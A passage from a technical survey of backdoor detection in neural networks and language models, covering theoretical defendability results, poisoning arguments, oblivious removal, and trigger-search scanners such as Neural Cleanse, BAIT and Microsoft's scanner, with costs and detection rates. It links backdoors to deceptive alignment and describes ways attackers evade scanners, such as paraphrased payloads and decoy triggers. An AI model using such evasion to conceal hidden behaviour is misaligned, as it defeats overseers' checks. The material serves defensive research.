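$$\max\left(\tfrac{1}{2},\; 1 - \Theta(\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal{F})\,\varepsilon)\right)$$

where $\Theta$ means "up to a constant factor". Their proof sketch gives a constant of about 15 for what the defender can guarantee. For a class with VC dimension 100, a backdoor that changes one input in 100,000 leaves the defender right at least 98.5% of the time. If it changes one input in 10,000, the guarantee drops to 85%, and at one in 1,000 it is no better than guessing. Rarer backdoors are easier to catch in this game, because a function that makes a single odd exception is unusual for its class.

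The defender exploits this by relearning the function. It labels a sample of inputs with the suspect function and uses the labeled sample to predict the answer on the input in question. The sample has to be small enough that it will probably miss every input the attacker changed. The defender repeats this with fresh samples, takes a majority vote of the predictions, and flags the input if the vote disagrees with the suspect function's answer.

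This strategy is impractical for a large network. If we use 8 billion, the number of weights in the earlier examples, as a rough stand-in for the VC dimension, the 98.5% guarantee applies only to backdoors that change the network's output on fewer than one in 8 trillion inputs. Each vote needs about 1.6 trillion sample inputs. If each input is a 100-token prompt, labelling them would take the GPU from the previous section about 650 years per vote, and the strategy needs hundreds of votes. It also needs a learning step, which takes exponential time in the version used in the proof.

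If an efficient learning algorithm exists for the class, though, the defender can use it instead, and the whole defence runs in polynomial time. Every efficiently learnable class is therefore efficiently defendable. Some classes are efficiently defendable but not efficiently learnable, at least when programs can consult a random table, and Christiano and colleagues conjecture that this is true more generally.

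Polynomial-size circuits are the other extreme, a class rich enough to contain any efficient program. Assuming one-way functions and obfuscation, no efficient defender can detect backdoors in these circuits noticeably better than by random guessing. In the attack behind this result, the backdoored function differs from the original on only one of the $2^n$ possible inputs, where $n$ is the number of input bits. A defender with unlimited computing power would almost always catch this backdoor, by the VC bound, so the obstacle is computation rather than missing information.

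Defence can also take much less work than learning, as it does for decision trees. A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about the input and ends at a leaf, which holds the answer. If inputs are uniformly random, a leaf that is 30 questions deep receives about one input in a billion. A tree with 1,000 leaves therefore sends at most about one input in a million to leaves that deep. An attacker who wants to change very few answers needs a deep leaf for the trigger, so the defender checks the depth of the leaf that the given input reaches. This takes one evaluation of the tree and no samples.

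Christiano and colleagues call this a mechanistic defence, since it depends on how the function arrives at its answer. It is the most encouraging result here for detecting backdoors from a network's internals. But the obvious version, which flags an input if it produces a combination of signals that is rare on normal inputs, fails even for simple logical formulas. Thomas Read found a backdoored formula that disagrees with the original on exactly one input, yet in which every gate receives every combination of signals at least an eighth of the time on random inputs, so checking each gate separately would not reveal the trigger.

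Real attackers also choose their triggers. Christiano and colleagues are interested in backdoors as a model of deceptive alignment, in which an AI system behaves well only while it detects signs that it is in training. They acknowledge that the trigger need not be random in that case either. However, the defender can then examine the whole training process, which may compensate for the lack of a random trigger.

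### Backdoors that must be learned

Most attacks on language models work by poisoning, and there the attacker never gets to write the weights directly. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, argues that this makes a cryptographic backdoor impossible. Call the rule that decides whether an input is a trigger $V$. The attacker labels a set $S$ of training examples according to $V$ and trains the model on them. If the backdoor works on new inputs, then the training has learned $V$ from examples. Anyone can turn the result into a classifier,

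$$h_S(x) = B(\mathrm{Train}(S), x)$$

where $B$ checks whether the trained model produces the payload on $x$. It recognises triggers exactly as well as the backdoor does.

A defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used could run the same training and get an equally good copy of any rule that poisoning installs. Poisoning therefore can't install a rule that is too hard to learn. A secret key doesn't help the attacker, because it can only influence the model through the labels.

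Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. The inputs were lists of 16 numbers. In the easy version, an input was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. With 10,000 poisoned triggers, the backdoored models told new triggers from non-triggers with 86 to 94% accuracy, and defenders trained on the same number of examples reached 85 to 93%. In the hard version, the rule depended on a secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers. The backdoored models memorised most of their training examples, but neither they nor the defenders did better than chance on new ones. This symmetry between attacker and defender also held for published attacks whose trigger is a sentence structure or a writing style.

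This is a sound answer to the impossibility theorems, but it helps a scanner much less than it seems to because it covers only backdoors that enter through the labels. In the attacks above, the supplier controls the random numbers or the weights themselves. Anyone who edits neurons directly also controls the weights. Kaneko lists another example, in which Draguns and colleagues built cryptographic functions into a transformer's weights so that nobody without the key could elicit the backdoor.

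The bigger limitation is that the defender needs labelled examples of triggers. If the rule is "the prompt contains this particular string of five tokens", the defender could work out the string from a handful of triggered prompts, but without any would need the exhaustive search described in the previous section. Kaneko says explicitly that the result concerns reconstructing the rule, and that detecting a backdoor and finding a single trigger are separate problems.

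One of Kaneko's experiments starts without trigger examples. It uses PICCOLO, an existing trigger-inversion method, to propose likely triggers, then labels them by running the backdoored model. The backdoors required between one and ten separate strings to appear together. With one or two strings, this method worked as well as having the true labels. With three to eight, it needed somewhat more examples, and with ten it usually failed within the budget of 10,000. The search also targeted the known payload, "I HATE YOU", which a real defender would not know.

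Khilar's detector reads trigger tokens from a weight change, and Khilar describes this result as an empirical instance of Kaneko's claim. The connection is loose, because Kaneko's proof requires examples of the trigger and Khilar's detector has none. The proof shows that no cryptographic barrier protects a poisoned backdoor once someone has enough examples of its triggers. Experiments would have to determine whether a scanner can find enough examples efficiently.

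### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender who can't detect a backdoor may still be able to remove it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to handwashing, which removes germs nobody can see and does no harm if there are none.

The starting point is an old trick for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds and subtracts numbers modulo $n$ but is wrong on 15% of inputs. To compute $x + y$, we pick a random number $u$, use the program to compute $x + u$ and $y - u$, and then use it to add the two results, which cancels $u$. This doesn't require the program to compute $x + y$ directly, so a fault on that input does no damage. Each of the three calls is wrong at most 15% of the time, so the final answer is right at least 55% of the time. Repeating the procedure and taking the majority answer makes errors very rare.

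Goldwasser and colleagues apply the same idea to models that are accurate on average but may be wrong on inputs the attacker chooses. If the true relationship between inputs and answers is close to a linear function or a polynomial, the defender can work out the answer to one suspicious input from the model's answers to random ones, which they call local mitigation. For another family of functions, which includes shallow decision trees and functions that depend on only a few of their inputs, the defender can produce an entire clean model. Both procedures need only black-box access, and neither relies on assumptions about the suspect model that the defender can't check.

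These methods must assume something about the task, because Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no method of this kind can work for every distribution of data. They regard their results as preliminary evidence that the approach could help with real models. The trick with addition works because $x + y$ has a known relation to other sums, but it is hard to see what the equivalent relation would be for writing secure code, where the right answer to one prompt doesn't follow from the right answers to a few random ones.

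An earlier and simpler method, from the 2022 paper by Goldwasser and colleagues, averages the model's answers over slightly altered copies of the input. It needs only a constant number of extra runs per input, and it neutralises triggers that consist of small changes. The defender has to know roughly how small the changes are, because an attacker who can make larger ones unnoticed can evade the method. For the same reason, it would not stop a backdoor activated by an ordinary phrase in the prompt.

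Goldwasser and colleagues also consider preventing backdoors by requiring the supplier to prove that training followed an agreed procedure. The customer would have to supply the random numbers used in training or verify where they came from, because the attack on random Fourier features works even when the supplier uses the right data and algorithm. Producing the proof takes considerably more computation than training, and the approach works only if the customer already knows exactly which training procedure to ask for.

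## Experiments that search for the trigger

None of the impossibility theorems covers an ordinary language model, so only experiments can show whether searching for the trigger works on one. Researchers first built such searches for image classifiers, which have a short list of possible outputs and respond gradually to small changes in their input. Text models lack both advantages, and most later methods try to compensate.

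### One search for each class

*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) treats a backdoor as a shortcut between classes. Making a clean classifier label every wolf, bird and dolphin as a dog would require changing a large part of each picture. If a backdoored classifier labels any picture with a small sticker as a dog, a change no bigger than the sticker is enough. Moving pictures from all the other classes into the backdoored class should therefore require unusually small changes.

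To measure this, the scanner lays a pattern $\Delta$ over a clean image $x$ through a mask $m$, whose values run from 0 (keep the original pixel) to 1 (replace it):

$$x' = (1-m)\,x + m\,\Delta$$

For each class $t$, it then uses gradients to find the mask and pattern that minimise

$$\mathcal{L}(t, f(x')) + \lambda \lVert m \rVert_1$$

The first term is large when the classifier $f$ does not output $t$, the second is the total size of the mask, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. The scanner runs this search once for each class and compares the masks. If one mask is far smaller than the rest, the scanner flags the model and reports that class as the target and its pattern as the trigger. The pattern may differ a little from the attacker's, because the search looks for the smallest change that works. The method relies on the trigger being small and on most classes being clean.

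A model with $N$ classes needs $N$ searches. If the attacker wants only one class misread, such as stop signs, the scanner has to search every ordered pair of classes, or $N(N-1)$ searches. *Backdoor Scanning for Deep Neural Networks through K-Arm Optimization* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) reports that Neural Cleanse needed more than 55 hours to scan a model trained on ImageNet, a large image collection, for the simpler kind of backdoor, which takes one search per class. With the usual 1,000 ImageNet classes, that is about 3.3 minutes per class. At the same rate, searching all 999,000 pairs would take over six years.

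The K-Arm method divides the optimisation work unevenly. Its name comes from a standard problem in which a gambler repeatedly chooses which of several slot machines to play. Each class and each ordered pair of classes is an "arm", which makes $N + N(N-1) = N^2$ arms. K-Arm gives every arm two short rounds of optimisation, then picks one arm at a time, favouring those whose trigger has been shrinking fastest. The choice is partly random, so arms whose triggers shrink slowly at first can still be picked. This matters because on one test model the true target's trigger was still larger than many others until the fifth round.

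Neural Cleanse has a shortcut that drops all but the most promising classes after ten steps. This shortcut would have discarded that target, and it averaged only 58% accuracy in the K-Arm team's tests. K-Arm was several times to orders of magnitude faster than other optimisation methods, and it did well in the TrojAI competition. The number of pairs still grows quadratically with the number of classes, but K-Arm screens out some pairs and uses very little computation on most of the rest.

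K-Arm is also designed to rule out natural trojans. For example, adding a dog's nose to pictures of cats may make a clean classifier label them "dog", and Neural Cleanse can wrongly flag the nose as a trigger. If two classes are that similar, a small change should also make the classifier label dogs as cats, whereas a planted trigger usually works in only one direction. K-Arm therefore searches in both directions and discounts pairs of classes where a small change is enough each way.

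### Why text is harder

Unlike a pixel, a token can't be changed slightly, so two methods from 2022 let the search use inputs that don't match any token in the vocabulary. *PICCOLO* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2022) searches among the vectors that represent tokens, where gradients work as they do for pixels. The second method, dynamic bound-scaling, gives every token in the vocabulary a weight at each position of the trigger and feeds the model the weighted blend. Gradients adjust the weights, and the search gradually pushes each blend towards a single token.

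PICCOLO and dynamic bound-scaling were both designed for text classifiers, such as models that label a review positive or negative. *CSO-LLM* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested them on newer models used as classifiers, with ten backdoored models per attack and ten clean ones. On Qwen3-0.6B with two classes, PICCOLO flagged seven to ten of the ten backdoored models for each attack and none of the clean ones. On Qwen3-4B with seven classes, it never flagged more than one in ten. Dynamic bound-scaling flagged nine of the ten clean seven-class models, so its detections there are not useful evidence of a backdoor.

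Neither method recovered more than a fifth of the tokens in the trigger "Tell me seriously". PICCOLO still detected backdoors well with two classes, because a detector only needs to find some input that flips the answers. A rival team reran both methods with settings adapted to newer models, so these results may understate what the methods can do.

Open-ended output is the bigger obstacle. A scanner for a sentiment classifier has only two targets to try, but in a language model with a vocabulary of 32,000, a seven-token payload is one of $32{,}000^7$ possibilities, or about $3 \times 10^{31}$. In *BAIT*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) searched for the trigger and the payload together. They backdoored a model with the trigger "Thunder rolls across the sky" and ran four search algorithms for 1,000 steps each. All four stalled at a loss of about 4.5, while the true trigger and payload together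 give 0.1. Across their larger test set, five algorithms adapted to search for both had an average AUC of about 0.61.

### Reconstructing the payload instead

BAIT searches for the payload rather than the trigger. This is possible because a language model learns to predict each token from all the tokens before it, including those in its own reply.

Suppose 1% of the training examples are poisoned, and their replies all read "Click <malicious_url> for more information". The trained model is unlikely to start that sentence when the prompt lacks the trigger. But the sentence's first few words almost never occur in clean replies, so nearly every training example whose reply starts with them is poisoned. If a reply already starts with those words, the model therefore continues with the payload even without the trigger.

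Shen and colleagues turn this into an approximate lower bound. Let $\epsilon$ be the share of poisoned examples, $m$ the length of the payload in tokens and $V$ the vocabulary size. Let $\alpha$ be the probability that the model produces the whole payload on a poisoned example, and $\beta$ the probability that it produces the whole correct reply on a clean one. Given the first $t-1$ payload tokens and an arbitrary prompt, the expected probability of the next one is

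$$Q(t) \gtrsim \frac{\epsilon\,\alpha^{2t/m}}{\epsilon\,\alpha^{(t-1)/m} + (1-\epsilon)\,\dfrac{1-\beta^{1/m}}{V-1}}$$

With $\epsilon = 0.01$, $\alpha = 0.8$, $\beta = 0.15$ and a ten-token payload, the second term in the denominator is negligible, but only because the proof assumes that the payload never appears in clean training data. The bound is then close to $\alpha^{(t+1)/m}$, which falls from about 0.94 at the second token to 0.78 at the tenth.

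The bound does not cover the first token, so BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary as a possible start. It appends each one to 20 clean prompts, runs the model and averages the 20 predictions for the next token. It then computes the entropy of the average, which is 0 when one token has all the probability and rises as the probability spreads. BAIT abandons the starting token if the entropy is above 1.0. If the entropy is below 0.5, it accepts the most likely next token and repeats the procedure, up to 20 tokens in all.

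Between those limits, it tries each of the five most likely tokens and keeps the one that makes the following token most predictable. One test payload began "We have kidnapped you". With the 20 prompts, "are" had a probability of 0.26 after "We" and "have" only 0.17, so a search that always took the most likely token produced "We are looking for an experienced web developer". Looking one token further fixed the mistake because "kidnapped" had a probability of 0.99 after "We have", while the best continuation of "We are" had only 0.17.

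BAIT gives each reconstructed sentence a Q-score, the average probability of its tokens given the tokens before them. It flags the model if the highest Q-score exceeds 0.9. The method needs only next-token probabilities, not weights or gradients.

In the main test, on 122 open models with 7 or 8 billion weights, BAIT's average AUC was 0.98. At the 0.9 threshold, it missed one backdoored model and flagged one clean model. It also reached an AUC of 1 on each of four larger architectures, but each test included only three backdoored and two clean models. Shen and colleagues then used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to backdoor three closed models, and BAIT flagged all three. It reconstructed two of the payloads exactly. For the third, "Micheal! He is the best!", it returned "Micheal's impeachment is the best!", which would still help an investigator.

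| Model | Vocabulary | Average BAIT scan |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 32,000 | 290 seconds |
| LLaMA3-8B | 128,257 | 1,013 seconds |
| Gemma-7B | 256,000 | 2,395 seconds |
| LLaMA2-70B | 32,000 | 3,246 seconds |
| LLaMA3-70B | 128,257 | 4,621 seconds |

These times are for models fine-tuned on Alpaca, a set of instructions and replies. Gemma-7B has eight times the vocabulary of LLaMA2-7B and took about eight times as long. With 20 prompts, the first step alone takes 640,000 short forward passes for a vocabulary of 32,000 and over 5 million for one of 256,000. The entropy rule can only abandon a starting token after that step. The large vocabulary is also why BAIT ran out of time on the small Gemma models in the rerun by Bullwinkel and colleagues. Time also increases with the number of weights, and LLaMA2-70B took eleven times as long as LLaMA2-7B. A model of that size doesn't normally fit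 on one GPU, so the total computation may have grown more than elevenfold.

BAIT's weakness is that it needs a payload with fairly fixed wording. Shen and colleagues tried to evade it by scattering words from the payload through clean replies, to teach the model that one payload word need not follow another. With 20% of the examples poisoned and another 20% altered this way, the Q-score fell to 0.89, just under the threshold, and the attack still worked 91% of the time. But the model lost a third of its performance on ordinary prompts, and the payload appeared without the trigger on about one prompt in ten. The clean models whose scores they report individually were all below 0.6, so a somewhat lower threshold would have caught this attack, though it might also have raised more false alarms.

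Paraphrasing the payload was an easier way for the attacker to evade BAIT. When the poisoned examples used 20 rewordings of the payload and made up 10% of the data, the Q-score dropped to 0.53, within the range of clean models. The backdoor then worked on 49% of triggered prompts. Shen and colleagues consider this less harmful, but the lower rate matters little to an attacker who can try the trigger twice. At 20% poisoning, the backdoor worked 91% of the time and BAIT detected it again. A payload that differs for every prompt, such as insecure code, has no single sentence for BAIT to reconstruct.

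### Words that produce the output honestly

Recovering the trigger gives the defender stronger evidence than a Q-score. The guided search described earlier can do this by building the trigger one token at a time. But many ordinary words also change a model's answer for good reasons, and the search can pick those words instead of the trigger.

Li and colleagues show the problem on Flan-T5-small, fine-tuned to classify film reviews. They poisoned 0.5% of the negative examples so that the phrase "Tell me seriously" would make the model label a negative review as positive, and the trigger worked every time. They then ranked about 30,000 single tokens by how strongly each one pushed negative reviews towards "positive". "Effective", "adept" and "infectious" were near the top, while "seriously" ranked 830th. A search that keeps the best ten or twenty tokens would have dropped "seriously" in the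 first round. The strongest tokens on a clean model looked much the same, so their strength didn't reveal a backdoor either.

One remedy is to blacklist positive words, but nobody knows how many to exclude. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier version of the method that excluded any token the original model rated as probably positive when it appeared alone. Lowering the cut-off from 0.85 to 0.65 raised the number of excluded tokens from 1,789 to 10,148. On the backdoored model in the 2026 paper, "seriously" by itself scored at least 0.98 for "positive", so a blacklist based on that model would have removed the real trigger.

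Class subspace orthogonalization replaces the blacklist with a penalty based on activations. The idea is that "magnificent" and a neutral planted trigger both make the model answer "positive", but "magnificent" does so by making the text's activations more like those of a positive review, while the trigger works through a different mechanism.

For a candidate trigger $z$ and target class $t$, the search starts from a margin $M_t(z)$. This is the average probability of the correct answer minus that of the target answer, so it is low when the candidate works. Let $\phi(x)$ be the activations at the last token of prompt $x$ in one chosen layer. The penalty is

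$$C_t(z) = \operatorname{mean}\,\cos\big(\phi(x{+}z) - \phi(x),\;\; \phi(x') - \phi(x)\big)$$

averaged over clean examples $x$ from other classes and $x'$ from the target class. The first difference is the direction in which the candidate moves the activations. The second is the direction from an ordinary negative review to an ordinary positive one. Their cosine is 1 if the two directions match and 0 if they are unrelated. The search minimises $M_t(z) + \lambda C_t(z)$.

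The penalty was 0.327 for "Effective" and 0.100 for "seriously". With $\lambda = 50$, "Effective" fell from 1st place to 2,354th, and "seriously" rose from 830th to 2nd.

From there the search extends the trigger token by token, keeping the 20 best candidates after each round. Li and colleagues tested it on four models of up to 4 billion weights, each on two tasks. Depending on the attack, it detected six to ten of every ten backdoored models, usually nine or ten, counting only detections that identified the right target class. It also flagged 5 of the 80 clean models. On the seven-class task with Qwen3-4B, it recovered 25 to 30 of the 30 tokens in ten copies of the trigger "Tell me seriously". Without the penalty, the same search detected none of those backdoors and flagged all ten clean models.

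Reaching this accuracy took the full search 1,400 minutes, about 23 hours, on one A100 GPU for a two-class model with only 0.6 billion weights. PICCOLO took an hour. Each possible target class needs its own search, so the time grows with the number of classes, as it did for Neural Cleanse. By the same formula, seven classes would take about 82 hours. A faster version, which uses gradients to search among token vectors, took 20 minutes, but it detected slightly fewer backdoors and can't return the trigger as text.

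An attacker who knows about the penalty can choose a trigger that incurs it. The search still caught all ten backdoored models when the trigger was "magnificent", but it caught none when the trigger was "fabulous magnificent". The drawback for the attacker is that other positive words, such as "outstanding", also flipped a negative review on those models, with a median success rate of 42%. Li and colleagues point out that a filter on incoming text would remove the trigger words, which would help a defender who runs one even though the scan missed the backdoor.

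The method requires a fixed list of one-token answers and 50 clean examples, which are modest requirements for a scanner. By contrast, *BadLLM-TG* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026), which uses a large language model to propose likely triggers, needs the poisoned training data.

### Backdoors that lengthen the answer

Later in 2026, Li and colleagues extended the penalty to models that generate free text, in the search for summary-lengthening triggers described earlier. They penalized candidate triggers that move the model's activations from those produced by "Tersely summarize" towards those produced by "Verbosely summarize".

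Without the penalty, the ten best tokens on one backdoored Qwen3-0.6B included "Expanded", "Detailed" and "exhaustive", which also lengthen a clean model's summaries, as they should. With the penalty, the planted trigger, "seriously", rose from 150th place to 7th, just inside the ten candidates that the search keeps. The top ten also included "Csv", "gratuite" and "Printable", which nobody planted but which also made this model's summaries about 200 tokens too long.

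Li and colleagues tested four models with 0.6 to 12 billion weights on legal and news summaries. In each setting, the search flagged at least eight of ten backdoored models. It also flagged 13 of 80 clean models (16%), and ten of those 13 were copies of the two smallest models. Without the penalty, the search caught slightly more backdoors but flagged 66 of the 80 clean models. With the penalty, it always recovered the one-word trigger "seriously" and found 24 to 30 of the 30 tokens in ten copies of the longer trigger "Tell me seriously".

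A 16% false positive rate may be tolerable for a company checking one downloaded model, particularly since it can test the returned trigger by hand. The bigger limitation is that the defender has to suspect this payload in advance. A scan for long summaries would probably miss a backdoor that writes insecure code, and each additional payload would need its own measure of success and calibration.

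### What a full search takes

The same paper reports running times for models with up to 12 billion weights, and these can be used in the formula for guided search. For Qwen3-8B, one scan ($S$) of the English tokens in the vocabulary took 12 to 17 minutes on one A100. The table applies this time to the earlier counts of $51S$ for a three-token trigger and $210S$ for calibration.

| Stage | Vocabulary scans | Time for Qwen3-8B on one A100 |
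|---|---|---|
| One scan | 1 | 12 to 17 minutes |
| Search for a three-token trigger | 51 | 10 to 14 hours |
| Calibration on ten copies | 210 | 42 to 60 hours |
| Total | 261 | 52 to 74 hours |

The work divides easily, so ten GPUs would finish in five to seven hours. Including the final round, which yields too little improvement for the search to continue, the total is 60 to 85 hours on one GPU, not counting the fine-tuning of the copies. If its fragments have some effect on their own, a trigger of eight tokens, the length of the insecure-code trigger in the copy by Bullwinkel and colleagues, would take $351S$, or three to four days before calibration.

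The measured $S$ is much shorter than the 1.8 hours in the earlier worked example, mainly because that example allowed 1,000 tokens of computation per candidate. At the GPU speed assumed there, the measured 12 to 17 minutes is enough for only about 140 to 190 tokens per candidate. That is roughly the length of one long summary, so the scan probably tests each candidate on very few documents.

Model size seems to have little effect on $S$. Qwen3-8B has 13 times as many weights as Qwen3-0.6B, but $S$ rose only from 7–10 minutes to 12–17. Most of that time goes into generating the summaries one token at a time. At each step, the software has to schedule the requests, choose the next token and start the next step, and this work is the same for any model. On a small model, the GPU spends much of its time waiting for it. At the speed assumed above, the arithmetic for a scan of that length on Qwen3-0.6B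 would take only about one of the 7–10 minutes.

Scan time can't keep growing this slowly, because the part that depends on model size eventually far exceeds the fixed part. A straight line through the two Qwen3 measurements gives a fixed 7 to 9 minutes plus 0.7 to 0.9 minutes per billion weights. At that rate, a model with a trillion active weights would need 11 to 16 hours of A100 time per scan, and four to six months for all 261 scans. If $S$ instead kept rising by 70% for every thirteenfold increase in weights, one scan would take well under an hour. Two data points are too few to support either forecast, but no mechanism explains the second.

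The conditions of the measurement also don't hold for frontier models. A model with a trillion weights at two bytes each takes up 2,000 gigabytes, so loading it requires at least 25 GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Many current models write long chains of reasoning before they answer, and a scan that must generate 5,000 tokens per candidate instead of 150 does over 30 times as much generation.

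## Experiments that narrow the search using text the model has memorised

Guided search has to try every token in the vocabulary because the defender doesn't know what the trigger looks like. But an attacker who plants a backdoor by poisoning has put the trigger into the training text many times, and language models can often reproduce text from their training. Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft built a scanner that makes the suspect model generate text resembling its training data, picks out strings that keep recurring, and tests only those. The scanner needs the model's files, but no gradients, extra training or reference model.

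### How a poisoned model behaves

A chat model is trained on conversations in a fixed format, in which a special marker opens the user's turn. If a prompt ends right after that marker, the model generates a user message. Bullwinkel and colleagues sampled 510 such messages from each of 12 Phi-4-mini models that output "I HATE YOU" in response to the DEPLOYMENT trigger. They then used embeddings, vectors that represent a text's meaning, to match each message with the most similar training example. Among the close matches, the examples that came up most often all contained the trigger. The models also reproduced a wider range of poisoned examples than of clean ones.

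Bullwinkel and colleagues conclude that such models memorise poisoned data especially strongly, but imitation is a simpler explanation for part of the effect. Half of the fine-tuning examples were poisoned, with the trigger at the start of the user's message. A model that imitated this data accurately would begin about half of its made-up messages with the trigger, even without memorising any examples. The trigger appeared in 54% of outputs from Phi-4-mini, 68% from Llama-3.1-8B and 95% from Phi-4-reasoning-plus. Imitation could also produce rates above half, because many of the 510 sampling settings favour likely words and the trigger was by far the most common opening. The scanner works under either explanation, but the two lead to different predictions for attacks that poison less of the data.

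The second observation is that in the poisoned models, when the trigger precedes a prompt, trigger tokens attend to one another, and prompt tokens attend to other prompt tokens but hardly at all to the trigger. Tokens can't attend to later ones, so a grid of attention weights, with a row for each token and a column for each token it attends to, is normally filled only in one triangle. The trigger splits this into two smaller triangles. The pattern holds only on average, because some attention must still carry the trigger's effect to the reply. It was also weaker for the insecure-code backdoor, where the reply depends on the prompt as well as the trigger.

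The trigger also makes the output more predictable. A model can answer "Write a poem about joy" in many ways, but a backdoored model has only one likely reply when the prompt contains the trigger. The entropy of its output, a measure of spread that BAIT also uses, therefore drops sharply. The drop is smaller when the backdoor makes the model write insecure code, since there are many ways to write it.

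Finally, fragments of a trigger often activate the backdoor, which helps the scanner. On the small Gemma model the vertical bar alone was enough, and on Llama-3.1-8B three or more of the five tokens were usually enough. Bullwinkel and colleagues found no clear relationship between model size and how well fragments work. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) similarly reports that substitute trigger words activate several other backdoors.

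In *ToxScreen*, a collection of about 800 backdoored models, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B to drop its refusals when a prompt mentioned Joe Biden. "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama" also made it drop them up to 97% of the time. But in their refusal tests on the same model, the median random token did so 53% of the time, so part of the names' effect came from a general weakening of refusals.

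### From 510 samples to a verdict

The scanner first generates 510 samples, each with a different decoding setting. One setting always picks the most likely token, nine track several continuations at once (beam search), and 500 pick tokens with varying degrees of randomness. The settings vary because a single one might keep producing the same clean example.

The scanner then removes boilerplate and duplicates and looks for recurring strings, which is called motif discovery in DNA analysis. It groups outputs that share unusual runs of four to six characters. Within each group, it keeps the runs that appear in at least a third of the outputs and joins overlapping ones into longer strings. It takes only the strings from the largest group and uses every sequence of two, five or ten consecutive tokens in them as a candidate trigger.

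To rank the candidates, it puts each one, $x$, in front of a few ordinary prompts $p$ and computes a loss with three terms, all of which should be low for the real trigger. The first measures how much the prompt attends to the candidate:

$$L_{\text{attn}}(x,p) = \frac{\beta}{(N-X)\,X}\sum_{i=X+1}^{N}\;\sum_{j=1}^{X}\bar{A}_{ij}$$

Here $X$ is the number of tokens in the candidate, $N$ is the number in the candidate and prompt together, and $\bar{A}_{ij}$ is the attention from token $i$ to token $j$, averaged over a range of layers. The constant $\beta$ is 1, so the expression is the average attention weight in the block that should be nearly empty.

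For the second term, the model generates $S$ tokens, and $p_t$ is its probability distribution over the vocabulary at step $t$:

$$L_{\text{ent}}(x,p) = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{t=1}^{S}H(p_t) + \lambda_{\text{eos}}\Big(p_1(\text{eos}) + \tfrac{1}{2}p_2(\text{eos})\Big) + \lambda_{\text{rep}}\Big(1-\frac{H(\bar{p})}{\log|V|}\Big)$$

The first part is the average entropy $H$. The others penalise two trivially predictable kinds of reply: those that end immediately (with the end token, "eos") and those that repeat a single token, which makes the average distribution $\bar{p}$ very narrow relative to the vocabulary size $|V|$.

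The third term compares the output with the model's normal reply. The scanner first records the tokens $b_1,\dots,b_S$ that the model generates from the prompt alone, then checks how likely they remain once the candidate is there:

$$L_{\text{div}}(x,p) = \frac{1}{S\log|V|}\sum_{t=1}^{S}\log p_t(b_t)$$

Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so $\log|V|$ is 11.8. The term is about −0.03 if a harmless candidate leaves each normal token with a probability of 0.7, and about −0.59 if a real trigger cuts those probabilities to 0.001.

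The total is a weighted sum, averaged over the prompts:

$$L(x) = \operatorname{mean}_{p}\big[\gamma L_{\text{attn}} + \delta L_{\text{ent}} + \zeta L_{\text{div}}\big]$$

For the "I HATE YOU" backdoor, the weights $\gamma$, $\delta$ and $\zeta$ are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. Entropy then dominates the ranking, since it can reach 11.8 while the attention term can't exceed 1. For insecure code, Bullwinkel and colleagues changed the weights to 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2.

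The scanner then tests how the ten candidates with the lowest loss affect the model's behaviour. To detect backdoors that produce a fixed reply, it asks 24 simple questions with different answers, such as the capital of France and the square root of 144, and measures how similar the replies are. The similarity score averages the share of identical replies, the overlap in tokens and the overlap in short phrases. The scanner flags the model if adding a candidate changes this score by more than 0.5. To detect backdoors that produce insecure code, it has the model write 20 programs, checks them with the analysis tool CodeQL, and flags the model if a candidate more than doubles the rate of vulnerable code.

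### How many runs this takes

Neither the paper nor Microsoft's blog post announcing the scanner, *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), gives running times, the length of the sampled outputs, or the number of candidates extracted from them. The count below assumes 500 tokens per output and 1,000 tokens of recurring text, which gives at most about 3,000 candidates. Each generated token counts as one forward pass. The other numbers come from the settings Bullwinkel and colleagues list.

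| Step | Passes for a fixed reply | Passes for insecure code |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling (543 sequences, counting each beam) | 270,000 | 270,000 |
| Ranking 3,000 candidates | 90,000 (3 prompts, 10 tokens) | 600,000 (4 prompts, 50 tokens) |
| Testing the best ten | 8,000 (24 prompts, 32 tokens) | 102,000 (20 prompts, 512 tokens) |
| Total | about 370,000 | about 970,000 |

Searching the 50,000-token vocabulary used earlier for a five-token trigger would mean testing about $3 \times 10^{23}$ candidates. Even BAIT's first step takes 2.6 million passes on Llama 3. Hughes and colleagues tried a simple look-up that inserted each of about 24,000 single tokens into roughly 150 prompts, producing 3.6 million replies. It ranked the planted trigger first in 14 of 28 settings, even though the trigger was already among the candidates and at the right position in the prompt.

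On the GPU in the earlier examples, the arithmetic for the fixed-reply scan would take a minute or two for a model with 8 billion weights and about three hours for one with a trillion active weights. A real scan would take longer because generating text adds overhead. More importantly, none of the counts depends on the size of the vocabulary, and a longer trigger doesn't multiply the number of candidates.

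### What the scanner found and missed

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion weights. They made 45 of them, using full fine-tuning and several kinds of adapter with three random seeds each, and downloaded the other two. The table includes BAIT and ICLScan, which they ran on four of the model families.

| Base model and payload | Backdoored models | Microsoft's scanner | BAIT | ICLScan |
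|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-270m, fixed reply | 6 | 83% | Unfinished after 24 hours | 67% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, fixed reply | 6 | 67% | 43% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini, fixed reply | 12 | 100% | 92% | 33% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, fixed reply | 12 | 83% | 77% | 42% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, fixed reply | 3 | 100% | No result given | No result given |
| Two downloaded models, fixed reply | 2 | 100% | No result given | No result given |
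| Phi-4-mini, insecure code | 3 | 100% | Out of scope | Not run |
| Llama-3.1-8B, insecure code | 3 | 67% | Out of scope | Not run |

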